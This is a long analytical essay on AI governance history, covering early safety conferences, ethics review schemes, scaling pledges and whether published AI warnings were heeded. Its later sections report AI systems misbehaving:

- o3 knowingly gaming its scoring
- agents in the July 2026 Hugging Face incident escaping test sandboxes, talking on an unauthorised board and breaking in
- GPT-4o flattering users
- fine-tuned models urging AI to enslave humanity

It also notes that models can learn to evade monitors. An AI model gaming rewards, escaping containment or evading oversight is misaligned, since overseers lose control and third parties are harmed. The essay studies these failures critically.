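By November 2026, when Pachocki proposed his speed limit, OpenAI knew a good deal about its models and had a large business that relied on improving them. Hassabis had wanted people to debate such questions decades ahead. DeepMind could have accepted a limit in 2015 without giving up much, but nobody knew enough then to specify what should be limited.

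Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described this problem for technology in general. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its social effects. By the time the effects are obvious, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He called this the "dilemma of control", now also called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

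More early research does not solve this problem. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only once people have built it, sold it and used it on a large scale. For example, nobody could have measured how a flattering chatbot affects lonely people before lonely people had used one.

Taken strictly, the dilemma rules out Hassabis's hope of having the answers ready before the technology. He relied on half of the dilemma himself when he told the BBC that lawmakers had nothing tangible to regulate. But *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* disputes that it is a true dilemma, and there may well be a middle period when people know enough to act and acting is still practical.

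Some answers also depend very little on how the technology works. Without knowing whether a model will be a chatbot or a robot, a government can decide who may order a company to stop training it, who pays for the damage it causes and where engineers should report an accident. A test for deception, however, has to suit a particular kind of model. Early debate should therefore have made the most progress on authority, liability and reporting, but it mostly produced research plans and principles.

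Collingridge wanted people to make choices they could easily reverse later, rather than rely on better prediction. An AI company follows this advice when it offers a new model through an API, which it can switch off, instead of publishing the weights.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman sat on the scientific organising committee of a conference held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The other members included academics from MIT, Berkeley, Cornell and Imperial College London, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The conference took place eight months before the BBC interview and is probably the best-documented example of the engagement Hassabis described.

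The event involved active engagement but was not very open. The organisers kept journalists out, and nobody could share what a speaker had said without the speaker's permission. The institute has since published slides from most of the talks, but not from Hassabis's or Elon Musk's.

After a morning of overviews, the programme had four three-hour sessions on AI and jobs, how and when people might build human-level AI, the law, and the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that improve AI would make progress extremely fast. Bostrom and Musk spoke in the intelligence explosion session, and Legg was on the panel. Much of the Future of Humanity Institute's research staff attended.

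The participants agreed on a list of research priorities, which CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, describes in *The future of artificial intelligence* as covering technical, legal and economic problems. The list accompanied the open letter that DeepMind's founders signed. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) summarises the letter as arguing that rapid progress had made such research timely. More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

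Nobody who signed had to stop or delay anything, which probably helps explain why the heads of an ambitious company and some of the people most worried about AI could all sign it.

The letter did lead to funding. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* announced that Musk had given $10 million for a research programme, and that July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. The grants ended long ago, but many of the people are still at work. The conference also helped to build the field of AI safety. Its photograph includes Orseau and Armstrong, whose paper on interruptions came out the following year, though they might have met anyway. It also includes Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded Transluce. Musk and Ilya Sutskever are in it too, and they started OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in December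 2015, so within a year of the conference some of those present were competing to build AI.

### Two sets of principles and an ethics board

Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Suleyman were its first chairs. The companies agreed to a short list of tenets, including protecting privacy and opposing uses of AI that violate human rights. They gave half the seats on the board to people from outside the companies.

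The Partnership on AI has more than 100 members. It has published practical guidance on topics such as labelling AI-generated images and recordings, and it started a public database of incidents involving AI. It cannot require its members to do anything. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had not seen enough evidence that membership changed how companies behaved. However, a company might have dropped a bad plan after a private conversation at the partnership without Access Now hearing about it.

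In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. The participants adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of those who took part in the final vote. Under these principles, which Hassabis signed, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and should put AI systems that can improve themselves under strict safety and control measures.

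The principles leave open what counts as strict, who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke them. The voting rule made these gaps likely, because each added detail would have lost votes. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 but did not make them enforceable law, so their effect still depends on the people who signed them.

Google's ethics board could have had much more power. DeepMind's founders reportedly made such a board a condition of selling their company in 2014, and Hassabis was still describing it as a work in progress at the time of the BBC interview. Google has never published the board's members or decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do. In March 2019, Google named the members of a separate outside advisory council, then dissolved it little more than a week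 later after employees protested about one of them.

### What biologists could do in 1975

The Future of Life Institute chose Asilomar for its association with the debate over recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments because they feared that bacteria carrying new toxins, antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Scientists generally complied.

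About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger, such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They advised against the riskiest experiments for the time being. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this advice into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to keep their funding.

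Berg and his colleagues had advantages that the AI researchers of 2017 lacked. They could name the experiments that worried them, and the people who did those experiments could stop. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most of the American ones depended on the same public funder. Hardly anyone was selling a product yet, so a biologist who waited a year might lose a discovery to a rival but would not lose customers or have to explain the delay to investors.

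In Collingridge's terms, the biologists acted in the middle period. The AI researchers in Puerto Rico were too early for a pause, because none of them could name a dangerous experiment that somebody was about to run. By the time they could, companies competing for customers were running the experiments.

The 1975 meeting was only a partial success. Its organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, and the guidelines did not bind privately funded companies. The accidents that people feared never happened, perhaps because the precautions worked or because the danger was always small. The government relaxed the rules over the following years.

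### Was it too early, and did it distract?

In March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, made the best-known objection to the early debate. He said he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Work on making a future machine safe may be wasted if nobody knows what the machine will look like.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference, replied that people who were planning to move to Mars would think about what to breathe before they left. AI companies had said they were trying to build human-level AI, so it was reasonable to ask what they would do if they succeeded. Ng was partly right about wasted work, though his sense of the timing has proved much less accurate. Much of the early research concerned programs that learn from scratch by seeking rewards, while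 the leading systems of the next few years learned mainly by predicting text, and some of the results did not apply to them.

Others objected that talk of distant dangers drew attention away from people AI was already harming. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2016 that worry about superintelligence distracted from discrimination by existing systems. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper "Stochastic Parrots", made a similar case in 2023 against the call for a pause on training.

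The Puerto Rico programme is a partial defence, because half of its themed sessions dealt with jobs and the law, including self-driving cars, military systems and finance. But it does not mention racial discrimination or privacy, although researchers could already study both. An audit described by Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, later found that programs for recognising gender were especially inaccurate for women with dark skin. The audit required a set of photographs and access to the programs, but no theory of future machines.

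It is harder to show that attention to powerful AI reduced attention to fairness. Musk gave his $10 million because he was worried about powerful AI, and he would probably not have spent it on fairness otherwise. The objection is stronger for officials, who have limited time and may prefer a long discussion of extinction to a dispute over software their own department has bought.

### The impact statements of 2020

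For 2020, NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, required each paper to include an impact statement on the likely social consequences of the research, both good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, note that the official guidance was limited and that authors were confused about how their statements would be assessed.

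*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. The average length was 169 words, and the shortest read "Not applicable". About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25 per cent for theory papers and 2 per cent for application papers.

Authors were more comfortable writing about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues found that synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They also found twice as many words for strengths as for limitations. They call this a crude measure, and it is, because an author who mentions a use in hospitals has described a benefit without using any of the counted words. Still, Nanayakkara and her colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and also found that some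 authors left out harms altogether.

In a separate survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, nearly half of authors had spent less than an hour on their statement, and the vast majority less than two. Only 16 per cent had asked anyone else for help. An hour is enough time to repeat concerns already familiar in the field. Bias, robustness and privacy were the most common themes in the sample of 300, while 6 per cent of the statements mentioned effects on workers.

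The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those subjects. So a company could take writing these statements seriously if it gave people the time. Few university groups could spare someone for this, and a doctoral student who found a serious problem had no obvious reason to publicize it.

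In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asks authors, among other things, whether they have discussed possible negative effects. The organisers said authors had wanted more guidance and flexibility. The discussion now counts towards the page limit, so it takes space from the results. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that one year was too short to show what the original requirement could have achieved with better instructions.

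### What authors change after a warning

Researchers write an impact statement at the end of a project, when they have collected their data and run most of their experiments. They can still describe a danger then, but removing it takes a lot of work. The same is true when a conference reviewer raises an ethical concern.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, looked at what happened to such concerns at ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. ICLR reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. The researchers found flags on 2,498 of 47,893 submissions, and 1,857 of the flagged papers had been rejected or withdrawn. They then searched for later public versions of those 1,857 papers and confirmed 446 matches by reading each submission alongside its later version.

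| What the authors changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 |
| Mainly the wording | 153 |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 |

In 83 per cent of cases, the research did not change. In the other 17 per cent, authors made changes such as removing people's identities from the data, restricting access to it or adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 full review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but dropped these concessions once the paper was rejected. One author told them that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers".

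These figures probably make ethics review look weaker than it is. About a quarter of the flagged papers were neither rejected nor withdrawn, and their authors had the strongest reason to satisfy the reviewers. The study could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Some reviewers will also have been wrong, and those authors were right to change nothing. Authors may not often change their methods after a technical criticism either, and that rate would be a useful comparison. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview agreed.

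Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit a paper. They would also like conferences to review a project's ethics before a full paper exists.

### Stanford's review before the money

Stanford had already tried something similar. Its Ethics and Society Review examines proposals for AI research before the university releases the grant. Researchers must complete the review to receive the money, even if it doesn't interest them.

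Funders commonly ask about social impact. But Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that funders' criteria usually refer to public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harm. University ethics boards in the United States look for harm, but only to study participants. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A program trained on public data may have no human participants, in which case no board reviews it.

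The Stanford process has four steps:

1. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. It describes the main risks to society, the principles they will use to reduce them and how the design of the project follows those principles.
2. The funding programme judges the proposals on merit in the usual way and sends on the ones it would like to support.
3. A panel from subjects including computer science, medicine, philosophy, history and sociology reads the statements and discusses them with the researchers, sometimes over several rounds.
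4. The panel makes a recommendation, and the programme releases the money.

Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to keep students from dropping out. It might concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep and neglect those most at risk. The researchers could deal with this at the start by recruiting an expert on inclusive education and testing the program separately on different groups of students. If they noticed the problem only after training and testing the program, they would be more likely to just add a paragraph about limitations.

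In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for at least one further round on all of the large grants and 29 per cent of the small ones, or about 16 proposals. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, possible misuse and unrepresentative data. In a survey afterwards, 58 per cent of the responding researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again.

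This 58 per cent and the 17 per cent at ICLR measure different things. At Stanford, researchers reported their own experience of a process that had just led to a grant, and "influenced" could mean a small change. Nishi and colleagues got the ICLR figure by comparing texts. Nobody has checked whether the Stanford projects went on to cause less harm, which would be difficult with 41 proposals and no comparison group. The timing is still a good argument for the Stanford design, because a researcher can easily change which data she plans to use before she has collected any.

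Earlier review has the drawback Collingridge described. The panel is judging a proposal, so it can miss whatever the researchers discover later. A second, shorter review before publication would catch some of this.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to something their researchers need, such as permission to hire. For a company that trains large models, computing time would be a more natural choice, so that nobody could start a big training run until a panel had read the plan. The panel would need some members the company could not dismiss, or it might end up like Google's ethics board.

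### Promises under competition

Some companies wrote down what they would do if their models became dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. This was close to what Hassabis had recommended, because the company decided how to respond before it had to.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, reserving the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2025, Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Hassabis explained that decision in a post he co-wrote, arguing that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition.

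The companies' reasoning has some merit. If a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the world may be no safer, as Bostrom's argument about narrow leads implies. But competition was foreseeable when the companies promised to pause, and a promise that lapses when a rival gets close fails when it matters most, because that is when pausing is hardest and the temptation to take risks is greatest. The episode also suggests that a company's own early commitment is much less reliable than one that somebody else can enforce.

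A company can still pause without having promised to. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026. The company did so after its agents had got out of their test environments, so it was responding to events rather than following a plan prepared beforehand.

### The intelligence explosion, again

On 28 September 2026 a Cambridge programme on AI science and policy published a paper by 22 authors from universities, companies and research groups. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Horvitz of Microsoft, who helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, according to Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026).

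*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) returns to a subject discussed for an afternoon in Puerto Rico under the title "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", this time with data. It cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 per cent of the company's internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, compared with 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic produced that figure itself. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of a system at once.

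Whether progress would then accelerate depends on r, the return to research effort. It is usually defined as the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research done on it doubles. If automated researchers take a year to double that total, the software becomes 2ʳ times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2ʳ times as many researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much work and takes 2/2ʳ years.

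| r | Researchers after the first year | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 times as many | 14 months |
| 1 | 2 times as many | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times as many | 10 months |
| 1.9 | 3.7 times as many | 6 months |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. According to 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper cites central estimates for r of about 1.2 to 1.9 from the history of three areas of AI research. If AI research were fully automated and returns of this size continued, progress could be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

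That calculation leaves out the supply of chips. The past returns came from human researchers who were also getting more chips every year, and millions of automated researchers might have to share the same chips for their experiments. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the authors call an explosion far from certain and list several things that could prevent it, including limits on computing power, slow training runs and tasks that resist automation. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. Company researchers see the newest systems, but they work for firms whose value depends on rapid progress.

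Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, through compulsory reports and auditors inside the companies. They also want governments to develop ways to slow an explosion down, such as a speed limit on capabilities and the power to shut down dangerous experiments, and to plan for emergencies, including large cyber attacks and the loss of control over an AI system.

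Only a few of these measures need knowledge that nobody had in 2015. A government that knew nothing about chatbots could have set up a system for reporting incidents, put inspectors in companies or decided who may halt an experiment. The Asilomar principles of 2017 already called for strict controls on AI that improves itself, and nine years later governments were still being asked to work out what those controls should be.

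Hassabis's estimate of "decades" therefore looks too long, even though AGI has not clearly arrived. Serious cyber risks are already here, and Hinton wrote in October 2026 that many leading researchers had only recently begun to think an intelligence explosion could happen soon. Researchers used the time to build a field that did not really exist in 2014 and to agree on principles, while companies used much of it to build the systems. Governments prepared far less than the early start allowed, partly because people such as Hassabis advised them to wait.

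According to Stan, the September paper mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, about 21 months after publication. Berg's group and the US government took 23 months to go from the 1974 moratorium to the first guidelines, and they were dealing with a few laboratories that had already agreed to stop.

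## Whether published warnings came true and were heeded

It is too early to judge the September 2026 warning about an intelligence explosion. Older warnings are easier to judge because events have had time to confirm or contradict them, but it is usually harder to find out whether anyone acted on them.

### Reward hacking

In June 2016 researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which described five practical problems that could cause accidents with AI. One was reward hacking, which the paper explains with an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If its designers notice that clean offices use a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

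They also predicted that reward hacking would become more common as AI agents and their surroundings grew more complex. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that exploits a flaw in the scoring system, just as a longer computer program is likely to contain more bugs. They added that an agent that had found an easy source of reward would not be inclined to give it up.

The warning was only partly a forecast, because game-playing programs were already exploiting glitches to win. That December, OpenAI published what became the best-known example, a program in a boat-racing game that learned to circle and hit the same targets because this scored more than finishing the race.

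Nine years later, METR found much more capable models doing something similar. Its post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is mainly about o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. On one large set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs. On a smaller set of AI research tasks, it cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 per cent), including all 21 runs of one task, according to METR's accompanying table. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program, or because they were harder.

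Unlike the boat program, which had no concept of a race, o3 often seemed able to identify its own cheating. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans to cheat was what the user wanted, it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably defended its actions. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. It also cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, although METR concedes that o3 may have recognised the story as artificial.

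It is harder to say whether reward hacking has become more common since 2016, because nobody has measured it the same way throughout. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, but had not compared their overall rates. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes methods for measuring reward hacking as still underdeveloped and often dependent on one model reading another's reasoning afterwards. The behaviour is widespread, though. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on 20 hard programming tasks, and nearly all of them tried to find the answer instead of working it out.

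### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a primary driver of the July 2026 attack, and illustrates the idea with the boat race from a decade earlier. OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking exercises, in environments it had tried to cut off from the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these exercises got online, shared what they knew on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The 198 unsolved exercises made up 93 per cent of those they discussed on the board during the attack.

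Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Either motive fits the 2016 description, since the agents were pursuing a score by means their designers had not intended. Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

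OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) anticipated less of the last three than of reward hacking. The cleaning robot it uses as an example works alone, and Amodei and colleagues mostly discuss systems with several agents as a possible way to prevent accidents.

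People at OpenAI certainly knew of the warning. John Schulman, one of the paper's six authors, was a co-founder of the company, and Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano all worked there later. Some of them acted on the warning early. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which describes how to train a program on people's judgements of which behaviour looked better, so that designers no longer have to write a scoring rule. But a simulated robot hand trained this way learned to fool the judges by hovering between the camera and a ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

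METR points out that companies have a commercial reason to stop reward hacking, because customers dislike software that cheats. Since the problem has persisted at several developers anyway, METR thinks it may be hard to solve. Punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. So the companies may have taken the warning seriously but lacked a reliable remedy.

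OpenAI had a partial safeguard, software that monitored models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, one of its teams had also seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related fault in July did not know how significant this was. The company now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

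### Malicious use

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) examined what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. The report came out of a workshop at Oxford. Its 26 authors included staff from the Future of Humanity Institute, both Cambridge centres and OpenAI, but none from DeepMind.

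The paper describes 19 kinds of attack as illustrations, "not intended to be definitive forecasts", and notes that some were already happening in a limited form. Treating them as forecasts is therefore a little unfair, but it is the only way to check for attacks that didn't happen as well as those that did.

| Attack described in 2018 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised fraud, eventually with impersonation on video | Criminals cloned an executive's voice in 2019, and a fake video meeting cost a company in Hong Kong about $25 million in 2024 | Happened |
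| Faster discovery of software flaws | A Google AI agent found an unknown flaw in widely used software in 2024 | Happened |
| AI that does more of the hacking itself | Anthropic said in 2025 that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude for most of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations | Happened |
| Crowds of human-like bots that overwhelm a website | Such bots are common, but the role of AI is hard to establish | Unclear |
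| Automation of criminals' routine work | Anthropic said in 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to help extort at least 17 organisations | Happened |
| Choosing victims by their ability to pay | The same criminal used Claude to set ransom demands, after the break-ins | Partly |
| Poisoning a consumer model's training data | Mostly demonstrations by researchers | No clear case |
| Copying a private model by questioning it | Researchers recovered a small part of one in 2024, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of imitating its models in 2025 | Partly |
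| Terrorist use of commercial robots and vehicles | Armed groups have used hobby drones, mostly with human pilots | Partly |
| Self-aiming weapons for unskilled attackers | None well documented | No clear case |
| One attacker with many autonomous drones | None well documented outside war | No clear case |
| Coordinated swarms | Ukraine's army has reportedly used small ones | Partly |
| Attacks from further away | Israel reportedly used a remote-controlled gun with AI assistance to kill an Iranian scientist in 2020 | Partly |
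| Automated surveillance of dissent | China was already doing this in Xinjiang | Happened |
| Fake videos of leaders | One showed Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender in 2022, and few people believed it | Happened |
| Personalised disinformation in swing districts | Little evidence that it affected the elections of 2024 | No clear case |
| Using AI to find influential people to target | Hard to observe from outside | Unclear |
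| Flooding channels with noise | AI text and images fill many websites, though often to earn advertising money | Partly |
| Manipulating what platforms show people | Romania annulled an election round in 2024 over an alleged campaign on TikTok, where the role of AI is uncertain | Partly |

By this rough assessment, six of the 19 happened, seven happened in part or in a different form, and six are unclear or lack a good example. Some of these judgments are debatable, and several rest on a company's account of how criminals used its product.

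The predictions were less accurate about timing. Of the six that came true, surveillance was already under way, and the most striking cases of AI finding flaws, hacking and helping with extortion came after the five years had ended. Among the new dangers, only cloned voices and fake videos of leaders clearly arrived on time. Brundage and colleagues cite experts who expected attacks sooner. In a 2017 survey at a security conference, 62 per cent of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. The best-known early case, a cloned voice, came in March 2019, although secret or undetected attacks could have come earlier.

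The list's 19 items also left out sexual images made without consent, although face-swapped pornography had appeared online in late 2017 and was already spreading. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of the fake videos it had located online were pornographic. The workshop had brought together experts on weapons, terrorism, cybersecurity and AI safety, and someone who worked with victims of online abuse might have noticed the omission.

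In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack it. Neither the 2016 nor the 2018 warning fully described such an incident. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered unintended harm from AI systems, but their examples were robots and game-playing programs. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected AI to automate hacking, but considered only cases in which a person or an organisation meant to do harm.

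Companies tried some of the 2018 recommendations. One was to assess the risks of research before publishing it, which OpenAI attempted a year later with GPT-2. Miles Brundage had joined the company by then and helped to manage that release, so the idea may have spread more through his job than through the report. Another was to offer central access to a model instead of giving it away. Companies later did this by selling access through APIs, but that also made them money, so they might have done it without the recommendation.

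Amodei was also an author of the 2018 report, so the head of Anthropic already knew of the warning when the hackers used Claude. Anthropic says it detected the campaign, closed the accounts and told the victims. That is a real response, though it came after the hackers had broken into a few organisations.

### Emotional reliance

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, published by Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues in April 2024, warned that people may come to depend emotionally on an assistant that talks like a person, and that a company could exploit this. It also warned that users may rely on a product whose maker is not adequately committed to them. Most of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, and others were academics.

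The 2024 report gave a thorough account of a danger that had already appeared on a small scale. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, his simple chatbot. In February 2023 users of Replika, a companion app, described something like grief when the company removed the app's erotic features.

Two months before the report came out, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The case became widely known that October, when his mother sued the company. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his death. Both cases involved the kind of reliance the report had described, though suicide rarely has a single cause and a lawsuit is not a finding of fact.

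OpenAI had its own evidence of the danger. In March 2025 it published research with the MIT Media Lab, including a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that people who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Lonely people may have chosen to use it more, so this does not show that the chatbot made them lonely.

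On 25 April 2025, about a month later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause of its model's sycophancy. This looks like reward hacking again, since the model earned approval by flattering people rather than helping them. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the results of a trial with users looked good and the company released it. OpenAI had its own researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of how it decided on releases. It also had no release test for sycophancy.

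OpenAI then added a sycophancy test. In October 2025 it made emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing and estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or about 1.2 million of some 800 million people, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. By then there had been deaths, lawsuits and extensive press coverage, any of which would explain these changes better than the DeepMind report does.

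It is also unclear how much the report influenced Google. In August 2024, four months after the report was published, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. Google may have discussed the risks internally, but it has not said so publicly.

### Gender Shades

The best-measured case of publication changing what companies did is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. They tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared the errors by gender and skin tone.

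The programs' error rate was at most 0.8 per cent for men with lighter skin and ranged from 21 to 35 per cent for women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publishing, much as security researchers do with a software flaw, and then named all three companies in the paper, including Gebru's own employer.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini describe repeating the test in August 2018. They added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

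| Company | Named in the first study? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first study | Errors on darker-skinned women, follow-up | Errors on all faces, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it named had released new versions. The two unnamed companies were still making errors at about the rates the named ones had started with. They could read the first audit too, so publishing the general problem apparently did less than naming the companies responsible.

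The comparison is good but imperfect, and none of the other warnings has a comparison group. The first round did not test Amazon or Kairos, so they may have improved from something even worse. The named companies may already have been working on better versions, and they knew which photographs the researchers had used, so they could have prepared for that particular test. Amazon also disputed the follow-up's methods.

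*Gender Shades* detected a harm in programs that were already on sale, rather than anticipating one. This probably helps to explain the study's success. Buolamwini and Gebru could score each company's program, any customer could compare the scores, and engineers knew roughly how to fix the problem, by training on more varied faces. Companies have no such fix for reward hacking.

Accuracy was only part of the ethical problem, because a program that recognises everyone equally well is also more useful for surveillance. In June 2020, two years after the study and within weeks of the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to American police. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but the protests over Floyd's death probably determined the timing.

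### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 a group of mostly independent and university researchers published *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which reported an unexpected danger. One senior author, Owain Evans, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The group used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. Then they asked the model about subjects unrelated to code.

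On a selected set of questions, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The trained model sometimes argued that AI should enslave humanity, or gave users dangerous advice. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant quietly harming its user.

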